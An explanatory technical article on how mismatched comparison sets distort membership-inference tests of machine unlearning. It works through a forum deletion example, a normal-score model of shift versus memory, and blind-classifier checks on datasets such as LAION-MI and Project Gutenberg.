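# How differences between datasets distort evaluations of machine unlearning

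## What a membership test for unlearning compares

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training records from a trained machine-learning model. Much of the interest in it comes from data protection law, especially the right to erasure in Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, counts erasure among the GDPR rights that people exercise most often. Copyright disputes and unsafe training material are other reasons for unlearning. A common way to check whether the removal worked is a membership test, which uses the model's outputs to assess whether the records targeted for removal still stand out as training data. The test compares them with other records that were not used in training, and the choice of those other records can determine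 the result.

### One deletion request

Suppose an online forum has fine-tuned a language model (continued the training of an existing one) on 10,000 of its users' posts. A former user who wrote three of those posts asks the forum to erase her data. Her three posts are the forget set, and the other 9,997 are the retain set. The model fine-tuned on all 10,000 posts is the original model. If the forum applies a quick correction to it, the result is an unlearned model. If the forum instead repeats the fine-tuning from the same existing model, using only the retain set, the result is a retrained model. To test the unlearned model, the forum also needs a comparison set of posts that were never used in training.

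Erasing the three posts from the forum's disk is easy, but it doesn't change the model. For some other kinds of model, deleting the training data does remove its influence. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of k-nearest neighbours, which stores its training examples and classifies a new case by looking up the most similar ones. Deleting a stored example leaves the model exactly as it would have been without it.

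A neural network has no such list. The training program takes a small batch of posts, measures how badly the model predicts them, and shifts the parameters a little to reduce the error. It then starts the next batch from the shifted parameters, so each post affects its own step and every later one. Shrishak (2025), in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report for the EDPB, lists this dependence among four obstacles to erasure. The others are that nobody knows how a given record affects the parameters, that the training program samples and orders batches at random, and that the learning algorithm can reach many different solutions. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, conclude that there is no clean way to find one training example in a model and remove it. Removal usually means training a new model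 on data that lacks the example.

That new model is also the standard for success. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for procedures whose result is at least approximately indistinguishable from that of retraining without the forget set. Because training involves chance, two retraining runs produce different models, so the definition has to compare distributions. If U is the distribution of models that the unlearning procedure produces and R is the distribution that retraining produces, exact unlearning requires U = R. Approximate unlearning requires Dist(U, R) ≤ τ, where Dist measures distance in parameters or in behaviour and τ is a tolerance. Yoon and colleagues accept several choices of Dist but only retraining as the baseline. Shrishak doubts that baseline because retrained models differ from one another. Comparing distributions partly answers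 this objection.

For the forum, retraining may well be the sensible answer, because a short fine-tuning run costs little to repeat. Retraining costs much more when the record is in the data for a large model's main training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from the start of training to final evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of unlearning methods, interprets the GDPR as giving a company 30 days to fulfil a request. Frontier developers spend far more on training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models. A developer could collect requests and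 retrain periodically, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, but only if it still holds the training data. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that retraining is usually the wrong response to an individual request, but concedes that this position has not yet been tested in enforcement.

### Influence, content and traces

People who call a record "forgotten" may mean that its influence on the model is gone, that the model can no longer reproduce or use its content, or that an observer cannot tell that a deletion took place. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

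A model's ability to produce a text's content is an unreliable sign of whether that text influenced it. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on BBC news articles, prompted it with the opening of each article in the forget set, and scored the continuation's overlap with the real text. The original model scored 58.4 out of 100, and a retrained model that had never seen those articles still scored 20.8. Gradient ascent, a method that runs training in reverse on the forget set, reduced the score to zero. But it also reduced to zero the model's score on questions about the articles it was supposed to keep, where the retrained model scored 55.0. A model that reproduces nothing from a text is therefore different from one that never trained on it. Yoon and colleagues found that a little further fine-tuning, or storing the parameters at lower precision, can bring back content that a model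 had stopped producing. Conversely, Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him.

Anyone who holds both the old and the new model can learn which records somebody asked to delete, even after a perfect deletion. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) deleted records from small fine-tuned language models by exact retraining, so the deleted records had no influence on the new fine-tuning run. They then gave a detector both models. Its two best versions ranked a deleted record above a retained one in more than 99% of pairs.

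Approximate unlearning methods can leave detectable traces. Brimhall and colleagues gave an observer the original image classifier and two candidates, one unlearned and one retrained. The observer identified the unlearned one more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the quick methods had pushed the membership score below that of a model that never saw the data. An unlearned model's membership score should therefore match the retrained model's, and driving it as low as possible is a mistake. The discussion from here on covers tests of influence, which are the tests that depend on a comparison set.

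### From a loss to an AUC

The simplest membership attack uses only the model's loss. For a language model, the loss on a post is the average of −log p over the post's tokens (words or pieces of words), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.30 per token, and a loss of 3.0 to about 0.05. Because training lowers the loss on the records it uses, a low loss suggests that a record was among them. The attack sets a threshold and labels every record with a loss below it a member. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) credits the attack to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom and colleagues, 2017), which found that overfitting, a closer fit to the training data than to new data, is enough to make such attacks work, though they can also work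 without it.

Suppose the original model gives the former user's three posts losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and gives three comparison posts losses of 1.7, 2.4 and 3.0. Any threshold between 0.8 and 1.7 separates the groups without error. After the forum applies its unlearning method, the losses on her posts rise to 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6, while the losses on the comparison posts don't change. At a threshold of 2.0, the test now identifies two of her three posts and wrongly flags one of the three comparison posts, though these counts depend on the threshold.

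The AUC requires no threshold. It is the chance that a random record from one group scores above a random record from the other. The membership score here is minus the loss, so records that look trained on score higher. The AUC is then the average over all nine pairs, where a pair counts 1 if the forget post has the lower loss, 0 if it has the higher, and one half for a tie.

| Loss on forget post | against 1.7 | against 2.4 | against 3.0 |
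|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The forget post has the lower loss in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. On the original model it was 9/9, or 1. A value of 0.5 would mean that the score tends to rank neither group above the other. Six posts are far too few to support a conclusion. If the losses fell in random order, seven of the twenty possible arrangements would give an AUC of 0.67 or more.

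An average over all pairs can also hide a few badly exposed records. If 20 of 1,000 forget records score above every comparison record and the other 980 mix with the comparison records at random, the AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. This looks like chance, even though those 20 records are fully exposed. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, at a low false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. To find the TPR at 1% FPR with 1,000 comparison records, the auditor sets the threshold so that ten of them score above it, then calculates the share of forget records above it. In the example, this is about 3%, made up of the 20 exposed records and about ten of the others, compared with 1% for a score that carries no information about membership. Three comparison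 posts are too few for this measure, because a single false positive makes the FPR 33%.

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite way. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and kept the other half as non-members. The loss attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, but at an FPR of 0.1% it caught no members. Its success came from recognising non-members by their high losses.

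### Which way the AUC points

The definition of the AUC doesn't fix which end of the scale means "trained on", and researchers use both conventions. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), larger scores indicate membership. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026), which reports the AUC together with the TPR at 1% FPR, likewise treats a lower AUC as a weaker membership signal. Lee and colleagues use the reverse orientation. On their news articles, the original model has an AUC near 0, the retrained model has 0.47, and models that overshoot, with abnormally high losses on the forget set, have AUCs above 0.7. Gulati and Wunder divide a record's loss after fine-tuning by its loss before, so low values also suggest that the record was trained on.

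Subtracting the AUC from 1 converts it from one orientation to the other. The forum's test, with an AUC of 0.67, would have an AUC of 0.33 under the reverse convention, for the same model and losses. A reader who applies "lower is better" from one paper to another can therefore mistake a model that still retains the records for a successful deletion. Even within a single orientation, lower is better only down to a point, so *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) uses the distance |AUC − 0.5|. That distance doesn't show whether the AUC was too high or too low. In all worked examples here, a high AUC means that the forget records look trained on.

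### The premise behind "near 0.5"

Evaluators usually infer from an AUC near 0.5 that the model has forgotten the records. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), for instance, interprets values close to 50% as matching the indistinguishability that unlearning aims for. Shrishak describes the same inference and calls it unreliable, because a well-built model may resist membership attacks even before unlearning, leaving the test nothing to detect. An auditor can guard against this by running the attack on the original model first. The forum's test would pass this check because its AUC was 1 before unlearning.

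Unlearning is defined by comparing how the unlearned model treats her posts with how a retrained model would treat the same posts. A membership test instead compares how the unlearned model treats her posts with how it treats other people's. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes comparing different records on one model from comparing the same records across models, and finds that most of the unlearning literature does the former. Other people's posts thus stand in for evidence the auditor doesn't have, which is how a retrained model would treat her posts. This substitution relies on an assumption that papers seldom state: *the model treats the comparison records as it would have treated the forget records had it never trained on them*. Gulati and Wunder, who make this assumption explicit, note that without it an AUC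 near chance need not mean that unlearning succeeded, and an AUC far from chance need not mean that it failed.

The privacy research that produced these attacks satisfies the premise by design. Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game in which a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same distribution. Deletion requests don't select records at random. The former user's posts are in the forget set because she wrote them and asked for their deletion, so they share her subjects, her style and the years in which she was active. Shrishak cites evidence that the chance of a deletion request varies with a record's class. Lee and colleagues split their news articles at random, but they acknowledge in a footnote that differences between forget and comparison records can move even a retrained model's AUC away from 0.5.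 Their leakage metric, PrivLeak, uses that model's AUC as its baseline.

Suppose the forum does retrain, and the retrained model gives her posts losses of 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 and the comparison posts losses of 1.7, 2.4 and 3.0, the same as the unlearned model did. By this measure, the quick method worked perfectly. The AUC of 0.67 arose because her posts were easier to predict than the ones the forum chose for comparison.

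## Work out how a mismatched comparison set changes the result

The forum's retrained model had an AUC of 0.67 only because of the choice of comparison posts. A simple model of the scores lets us calculate such errors, including the more dangerous kind that makes a failed deletion look complete.

### Shift plus memory

Suppose the comparison records' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the forget records' scores follow N(d + m, 1). The term d is the distribution shift, which is how much higher the forget records would score on average than the comparison records on a model trained on neither. The term m is the remaining memory, which is the extra score the forget records get from having been used in training, and it is zero on a retrained model. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026)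 defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a record in the training set, which corresponds to m.

The AUC follows in two lines. Draw a forget score F and a comparison score C at random. Means subtract and variances add, so

F − C ~ N(d + m, 2)

AUC = P(F − C > 0) = Φ((d + m)/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the formula for people with and without a medical condition. It is only an illustration here, because real membership scores may not be normal or have the same spread in both groups. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes that the normal model is theoretical and doesn't occur in real life, but also that the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The formula therefore holds whenever some order-preserving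 rescaling would make both groups normal with the same spread.

Because d and m enter the formula only as a sum, an audit cannot determine their separate values from one AUC alone.

### Four cases

| d | m | AUC | Usual conclusion | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.64 | Memory remains | Memory remains |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | Memory remains | The deletion was perfect |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | The model has forgotten | Memory remains |
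| −0.5 | from 1 to 0.5 | from 0.64 to 0.50 | Unlearning removed everything | Half the memory remains |

With matched groups, an AUC of 0.64 correctly indicates that the deletion was incomplete. But the forum could get the same 0.64 after a perfect deletion if the comparison posts were harder to predict than the former user's. If they were easier to predict, d would be negative and would offset the memory the test is meant to detect.

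The last row is the most troublesome because a sensible check misses the error. The auditor first runs the attack on the original model, finds an AUC of 0.64, and concludes that the attack can detect these records. After unlearning, the AUC is 0.50, so the unlearning appears complete. But the method has removed only half of the model's memory of the records. Removing the rest would have lowered the AUC to 0.36, which would look like overshooting. A developer who adjusts an unlearning method until the AUC reaches 0.5 would therefore stop halfway and reject settings that remove all of it.

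When a method overshoots, m is negative. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) describes an extra calibration step added to 14 unlearning methods. The step lowered the loss attack's average AUC from 0.85 to 0.17, but the AUC's distance from 0.5, averaged over five attacks, only fell from 0.33 to 0.32. A positive shift can hide overshooting as well. For example, if d is 0.5 and m is −0.5, the AUC is 0.50.

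Switching the metric to TPR at 1% FPR doesn't separate the two terms either. In the same model, the formula in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* gives a TPR of Φ(−2.33 + d + m), which depends only on the sum of d and m. The TPR is 3.4% in each of the first two cases and 1% in the third.

### What a before-and-after comparison recovers

Reporting the fall in AUC from the original model to the unlearned one doesn't reliably cancel d, even though d affects both. If d stays constant, it cancels in the units of the model: (d + m₁) − (d + m₂) = m₁ − m₂. But the AUC can't exceed 1, and a strong shift pushes it into the flat part of the curve, where the same difference m₁ − m₂ produces a smaller fall in AUC.

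| d | AUC at m = 0 | AUC at m = 0.5 | Change in AUC | TPR at 1% FPR, m = 0 | TPR at 1% FPR, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.138 | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.961 | 0.040 | 37% | 57% |

When d is 2, the same memory changes the AUC less than a third as much but changes the TPR about eight times as much, by 20 percentage points instead of 2.4. Two audits with different comparison sets can therefore give different estimates of how much a method removed, even if it removed the same amount in both.

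A shift of 2 is realistic. Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The loss attack had an AUC of about 0.6 when the other half served as non-members, and above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration. In the simple model, the first AUC gives an m of about 0.36 and the second gives a d + m of at least 2.3, so d is near 2, several times larger than m. Their image experiment had a milder shift, with members that were 90% clean pictures and 10% noisy ones, and non-members that were 10% clean and 90% noisy. The AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.65 for matched groups, so d was about 0.3.

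Inverting the formula, d + m = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), undoes the compression if the scores are normally distributed. When the AUC is near 1, though, small errors in it become large errors in d + m. Raising the AUC from 0.990 to 0.995 adds more than a third of a standard deviation. Even an exact difference in d + m before and after unlearning shows only how much memory was removed, not how much remains. A fall in AUC from 0.64 to 0.50 fits complete forgetting with d = 0 just as well as it fits the last case above.

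The shift may also change during unlearning. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports an experiment in which unlearning 5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures typically changed an image classifier's predictions more on pictures it had never seen than on those it retained. The scores of comparison records can therefore change even though the auditor assumes they are fixed. This evidence is limited because it comes from estimated effects for 100 pictures of each kind in a single network.

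A retrained model was not trained on the forget set, so its result supplies the missing d. Subtracting that result helps, but a coarse measure can still discard useful information. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, show this with six invented records, A to F. On the retrained model, their attack gives the records probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 of belonging to the forget set, and it classifies any record at 0.5 or above as a member of that set. One faulty unlearning method raises each forget record's probability by 0.1, and a worse one raises it by 0.2.

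If the forget set is D, E and F, neither addition changes any of the attack's guesses, because D stays below the threshold and E and F were already above it. The attack is right about four of the six records on all three models, so subtracting the retrained result leaves zero for both faulty methods. If the forget set is A, B and C, the attack is right about two records on the retrained model, three after the first method and four after the worse one. The zeros for D, E and F come from the fixed threshold. The AUC for that forget set would be 0.56 on the retrained model, 0.61 after the first method and 0.72 after the worse one, which ranks the methods correctly.

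### Where the shift comes from

The forum could create a shift by collecting its comparison posts after the fine-tuning run. Newer posts mention new products and events, and may cover different subjects. Posts from a different forum add differences in source and format, such as signature lines or quoted replies that a model predicts almost perfectly. These differences tend to occur together. As Even and colleagues note, evaluators of language models often take documents from before the training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members, and the two sets then differ in topic and style as well as date.

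Length affects both the mean and the spread of the scores. A long post tends to have a lower average loss than a short one because its later tokens have more context. Short posts' average losses also vary more because they cover fewer tokens. If the forget scores have standard deviation σ instead of 1, the AUC becomes Φ((d + m)/√(1 + σ²)), as *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* sets out. With σ = 2 and d + m = 0, the AUC is exactly 0.50, but 12% of the forget records score above the threshold that only 1% of comparison records pass. An auditor could mistake this difference in spread for a small group of badly exposed records.

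Cutting every text at the same number of tokens removes differences in length only if the texts reach the limit. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, every scored book excerpt reached the 512-token limit, but only two to five of 1,300 scientific abstracts did. They therefore decline to say whether the type of text or the truncation explains the different results on the two collections.

Even at equal length, a post that says "Thanks, that worked" is easier to predict than a list of part numbers. Gulati and Wunder's loss ratio adjusts for how hard each record was to predict beforehand, but they warn that it doesn't correct for a mismatch between the populations the records come from.

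Filtering is easier to overlook, because both groups can come from the same source and period. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *OLMo-Detect* that the training data of OLMo 2, an openly documented family of language models, includes Stack Exchange questions with at least three votes, answers with at least five, and code from repositories with at least two GitHub stars. An auditor who draws non-members at random from the material these filters rejected is comparing the training data with lower-quality material. Shi and colleagues instead chose members just above each quality threshold and non-members just below it.

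Cleaning the comparison set can itself make it differ from the training data. Auditors often discard candidates that share passages with the training data, since they are not truly unseen. The remaining texts contain fewer stock phrases and are likely to be less typical of their kind. In six text collections they tested, Even and colleagues trace the known bias to this sort of deduplication. The overlap filter that Shi and colleagues used left no arXiv papers to serve as non-members.

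The forget set can be the unusual group too. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, point out that deletion requests may cluster by user, by a jurisdiction whose residents exercise a privacy right, or by a sensitive topic. In the extreme case, the forget set is a whole class of pictures or everything one author wrote. Most published evaluations avoid the problem by drawing the forget set at random, which Tu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating which records people will ask to delete. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the absence of a distribution shift a condition of its audit. Its text experiments draw both groups at random from the same collection of Wikipedia articles. This keeps d close to zero, but it doesn't test a method on the kind of request the forum received.

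### Why the sign is hard to predict

A mismatch can raise or lower the AUC, so auditors can't treat the result as an upper limit on how much the model remembers. Shi and colleagues tested 14 membership attacks on seven kinds of text. They started with members and non-members matched on properties such as date, wording and quality, then replaced the matched members with random ones, keeping only the number of texts and tokens the same. After the change, the AUC rose significantly in 43 of the 98 combinations of attack and text type and fell significantly in 20.

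On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the plain loss attack rose by 0.29, while the AUC of an attack that divides the loss by the text's compressed file size fell by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42. These changes are large given that the best attack on the matched groups averaged an AUC of 0.68, which is 0.18 above chance. Differences in memorisation may explain some of them, because the random members are different texts and the models may have memorised them to a different degree. Still, the two AUCs moved in opposite directions on the same records, so an auditor can't infer the direction of the bias from the datasets without also knowing which score the attack uses.

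It also depends on what else the model learned. Suppose the former user wrote about beekeeping, and many other people's posts on the subject stay in the retain set. A retrained model learns about beekeeping from those posts, so it predicts hers well despite never having seen them. If the comparison posts cover hobbies that are rare in the retain set, d is positive, and training on the retain set makes it larger. The same thing happened with the book excerpts that Gulati and Wunder used. On their scale, a low AUC suggests membership. The AUC was about 0.46 before fine-tuning but 0.12 and 0.26 on two models fine-tuned only on retained excerpts, so a check on the base model would have missed the problem.

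Suppose the forum has to delete every post about beekeeping, and its comparison posts cover subjects that remain. The retrained model was trained on the comparison subjects but not on beekeeping, so it gives the deleted posts higher losses, and d is negative. Deleting a whole class or topic can therefore produce the shift that hides a failure, unless the comparison set contains unseen records of the same class or topic.

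### Measuring the forget set on two models

Guo and Cao encountered the ambiguity while studying certified unlearning, which mathematically bounds how far the unlearned model's distribution can be from the retrained model's. They deliberately made the deletions uneven, for example by making records in two of ten picture classes far more likely to be deleted. Under such a shift, they write, a high AUC in the usual membership test may reflect real forgetting or "spurious drift from distribution shift". That test treats a high AUC as evidence of forgetting, the reverse of the convention used here, but in both cases the AUC mixes the effect of deletion with a difference between groups.

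Guo and Cao instead compare the forget set with truly unseen data, on both the unlearned model and a retrained one. With CIFAR-10, the attack scored 56.0% on the retrained model and 53.3% on a model unlearned with an earlier method. In the comparison for their own method, it scored 55.8% on the retrained model and 54.4% on the unlearned one. They call this measure an AUC in the text and an accuracy in the table, so it would be unsafe to convert it into a value of d. They attribute the retrained models' higher scores to retraining on a different distribution.

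Guo and Cao state that values closer to 50% indicate stronger unlearning. By that standard, both unlearned models did better than the retrained models they should imitate, and the earlier method did better than Guo and Cao's. Ranking the methods by distance from the retrained model reverses the order, because Guo and Cao's method is 1.4 percentage points away and the earlier one is 2.7.

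## Test whether the two sets can be told apart without the model

Guo and Cao had a retrained model for reference. An auditor without one can still check whether the forget and comparison sets differ, using a test that doesn't involve the audited model. If a classifier can identify each record's set from the records alone, a membership score may reflect the same difference. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, call this a blind attack, and its result is often called a blind baseline. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, states that the sets should be similar enough that someone who sees only a record's text can guess its set no better than chance.

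### Labels, splits and held-out scores

The former user's three posts are too few to train a classifier on, so suppose the forum audits a batch of requests. Fifty former users want 1,000 posts erased, and the forum has picked 1,000 posts by fifty other people for comparison. The auditor labels the forget posts 1 and the comparison posts 0, trains a classifier on 80% of the records, and uses it to score the remaining 20%. The AUC on these held-out records is the blind score. It may depend on the split, so the auditor repeats the procedure with other splits and averages the results. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, averaged five runs, and Das and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation.

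Testing the classifier on held-out records is essential because a flexible classifier can separate any two sets of texts by memorising their full wording. It would then reach an AUC of 1 on its training records even if the forum had assigned every post to a set at random.

Authors who appear on both sides of the classifier's train-test split cause a similar error. Suppose the forum had assigned its hundred users to the two sets by coin toss, so that the sets did not differ systematically. If one user signs every post "Cheers, Dave", the classifier can learn the signature from the 80% of his posts used for training and recognise it in the rest. The blind score would then be high only because the classifier had learned to recognise individual users. The auditor should therefore put all of a user's posts on the same side of the split, and do the same with any other source that contributes several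 records. Das and colleagues measured the effect on BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.914 with an ordinary split and 0.803 when no author appeared on both sides. Separating the authors removed about a quarter of the classifier's advantage over chance, so most of the difference between the sets was real.

With 200 independent held-out posts from each set, the AUC of a classifier that can't tell the sets apart varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a score of 0.55 is weak evidence of a shift. Posts by the same user resemble one another, which makes the standard deviation larger. It is better to shuffle the labels many times, user by user, and retrain the classifier each time to see how often it reaches the real score. In Braun's simulations, a method that kept the trained classifier fixed gave false positives in up to 9% of tests,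 compared with 2% for shuffling and retraining.

Sets that were split at random can pass this test. Meeus and colleagues applied their classifier to seven parts of the Pile, a large text collection whose curators set aside test documents at random, and obtained AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. By contrast, in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) drew members and non-members from different collections in six audits. They require an audit to pass a blind check before it reaches any verdict, and all six failed.

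### Dates, words and rare strings

Date extraction is the simplest technique. A short program finds the latest date mentioned in a text. If that date falls before a chosen threshold, the program labels the text a member, because people seldom mention specific future dates. The rule mislabels a new post that discusses only the distant past. On WikiMIA, whose members and non-members come from different years, it caught 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published membership attack caught 43.2%.

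A bag-of-words classifier uses how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Meeus and colleagues count every word that appears in at least 5% of the training documents and give the counts to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They use 500 trees with a maximum depth of two, so each tree applies at most two tests in a row, such as whether "update" occurs in a post and then whether "thanks" occurs more than once. Each final group must contain at least ten documents, which stops a tree from singling out individual texts. The auditor can also see which words contributed most to the forest's decisions and use them to work out what to repair. In the forum's case, the name of a recent product would point to a difference in date, and the words that introduce a quoted reply would point to a difference in format.

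This classifier drops words found in fewer than 5% of documents, so it misses rare words that could help tell the sets apart. Das and colleagues look for these with a greedy search over n-grams, which are runs of one to five words or characters. For each n-gram, they calculate the share of members that contain it (its TPR) and the share of non-members that contain it (its FPR). Suppose the forum's training part has 800 posts from each set, and a phrase occurs in 24 forget posts and one comparison post. Its TPR is 3%, its FPR is 0.125%, and the ratio of TPR to FPR is 24. The auditor adds n-grams to a list, highest ratio first, until the list flags 1% of the comparison posts, then labels a held-out post a member if it contains anything on the list. The auditor should recalculate the FPR on the held-out posts, because phrases chosen for their rarity in one sample may be more common in another.

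### Images and tables

The same procedure applies to images, with different features. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) groups small distinctive patches of images into a vocabulary of "visual words" and counts them, as a bag of words does for text. It also records each image's fine texture, coarse pattern of light and dark, and distribution of colours. A simple classifier, such as logistic regression, learns from these numbers, and its score is averaged over five folds. On VL-MIA-DALL-E, a benchmark for models that process both images and text, the blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.999, while the best published attack reached 0.84. *FiMMIA* also has a version for audio, based on features such as pitch and loudness.

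*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* instead checks its image sets with a linear classifier on features from a pretrained vision network. These features are richer, but Emelyanov and colleagues prefer simple statistics to a large network for this purpose. A pretrained network may also have been trained on some of the records, which would mean the test isn't blind.

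In a table, each column can be used directly as a feature. The auditor should run the classifier once on only the fields that the audited model receives and once with the metadata added. A field that the model never receives can't directly change the model's score, but it can show how the two sets came to differ. For the forum, useful metadata would include the upload date, forum section, account age and post ID, which usually rises over time and so indicates the date.

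### Two datasets that the curators had matched

LAION-MI is a dataset whose curators tried to remove the distribution shift between members and non-members. The members are captioned images from LAION, a collection gathered from the web to train image models. The non-members come from a sister collection with captions in other languages. The curators discarded images below LAION's threshold for visual quality and machine-translated the captions into English. They then trained a classifier on the captions and chose a subset in which it could hardly separate the two groups on average. A plot of the two distributions seemed to confirm the match.

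Das and colleagues looked at individual characters instead. The members' captions were original web text, mostly in English, whereas a translation program had produced the non-members' captions. A non-breaking space, which that program cannot produce, occurred in 0.30% of members and in no non-members. The Cyrillic letter "о" occurred in 0.23% of members and 0.03% of non-members. Each trace is rare, but a greedy search over strings of up to five characters combined enough of them to identify 8.9% of members at an FPR of 1%. The best membership attack, which used the model, identified 2.5%.

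This difference barely shows in an average measure such as AUC. A rule that flags 8.9% of one group and 1% of the other, and ranks the records no further, has an AUC of (1 + 0.089 − 0.01)/2, or 0.54. The sets matched on average but differed in their tails, the small share of unusual records that determine the result at a low false-positive rate. An auditor who plans to report TPR at 1% FPR therefore needs the blind score on that measure too. That measure also requires a larger sample, since 1% of 200 held-out comparison posts is only two posts.

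Members and non-members in LAION-MI can be told apart by their captions, but not by their images. Using the images alone, Emelyanov and colleagues identified 1.11% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, which is about chance. If a membership attack gives the model both the image and its caption, the auditor has to test both.

The second case involves Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. The members are books from a training collection assembled by February 2019, and the non-members are books that the library added later. The curators kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910 so that the two groups would have similar publication years. But the library had still added the two groups at different times, and its standard preface had changed in the meantime. For instance, links that ended in ".htm" later ended in ".html". A greedy search over the first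 1,000 characters of each book caught 55.1% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 18.8% for the best attack.

The two sets can still be told apart after the preface is deleted. Das and colleagues identified 16.6% of members from the text of the books alone. Meeus and colleagues, some of whom had built the dataset, removed the first and last 10% of every book, and the AUC of their bag-of-words classifier fell only from 0.997 to 0.889. The most predictive remaining words included the old spelling "mediæval" and racial terms that are now considered offensive. Books that went online later contained fewer of these words, even though the sets had been matched so that the originals dated from the same decades.

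### Running the same score on a second model

A word classifier may find differences that don't affect the membership score. For example, a changed file ending identifies a Gutenberg book but probably has little effect on a language model's average loss over the whole text. An alternative is to run the audit's own scoring procedure on a second model that was trained on none of the records. If the scores still separate the two sets, the separation must come from differences between the records, and those differences affect this kind of score.

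Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, did this for models that fill in missing values in tables. Such a model receives some labelled rows and predicts the labels of others without changing its parameters. To infer whether a whole table had been in the training data, the researchers altered it in various ways and recorded how the predictions changed. For one alteration, they copied the rows to be predicted into the labelled examples with false labels, expecting the false labels to change the predictions less if the model had memorized the table. They trained a classifier on these measurements to distinguish tables that had been in the training data from those that had not.

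They then repeated the procedure on TabPFN-2.5, keeping the original membership labels. TabPFN-2.5 had been trained on artificial tables generated afresh for every batch, so it had seen none of the tables in the test. With the strongest classifier, the AUC was 0.994 for the first model, SAP-RPT-1-OSS, and 0.689 for TabPFN-2.5. The two sets of tables could therefore be partly told apart without any memory of them, but the large gap between the AUCs suggests that SAP-RPT-1-OSS had retained something of its training tables.

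For another model, TabDPT, the result depended on the classifier. The AUC was 0.722 with boosted decision trees, above the blind baseline of 0.662, but 0.675 with logistic regression, slightly below the blind baseline of 0.686. This is at best modest evidence of memorization, because TabDPT had only 123 training tables and the uncertainty on each AUC was about 0.035.

The method assumes that the two models would respond to the records in the same way if neither had been trained on them. Wahdany and colleagues found that the classifier relied on largely different measurements for the two models. They take this as a sign that membership and distribution shift leave different traces, but it also means that the second model's AUC need not equal the shift's contribution to the first model's AUC. The forum could use its model from before fine-tuning as the second model, although a check of this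 kind missed the mismatch in Gulati and Wunder's book excerpts. The auditor must also be sure that the second model was not trained on the records. This is certain for TabPFN-2.5, because its training data was artificial, but it is certain for few language models.

### What a high or low blind score means

A high blind score rules out the usual reading of the membership test, whether the AUC is near 0.5 or well above it. The model may still remember the data. Das and colleagues conclude that the evaluations they examined reveal nothing about leakage, so those evaluations aren't evidence of forgetting either. The blind score also doesn't measure the size of the error. A classifier can identify every record by its file ending whether d, the shift in the membership score, is large or small.

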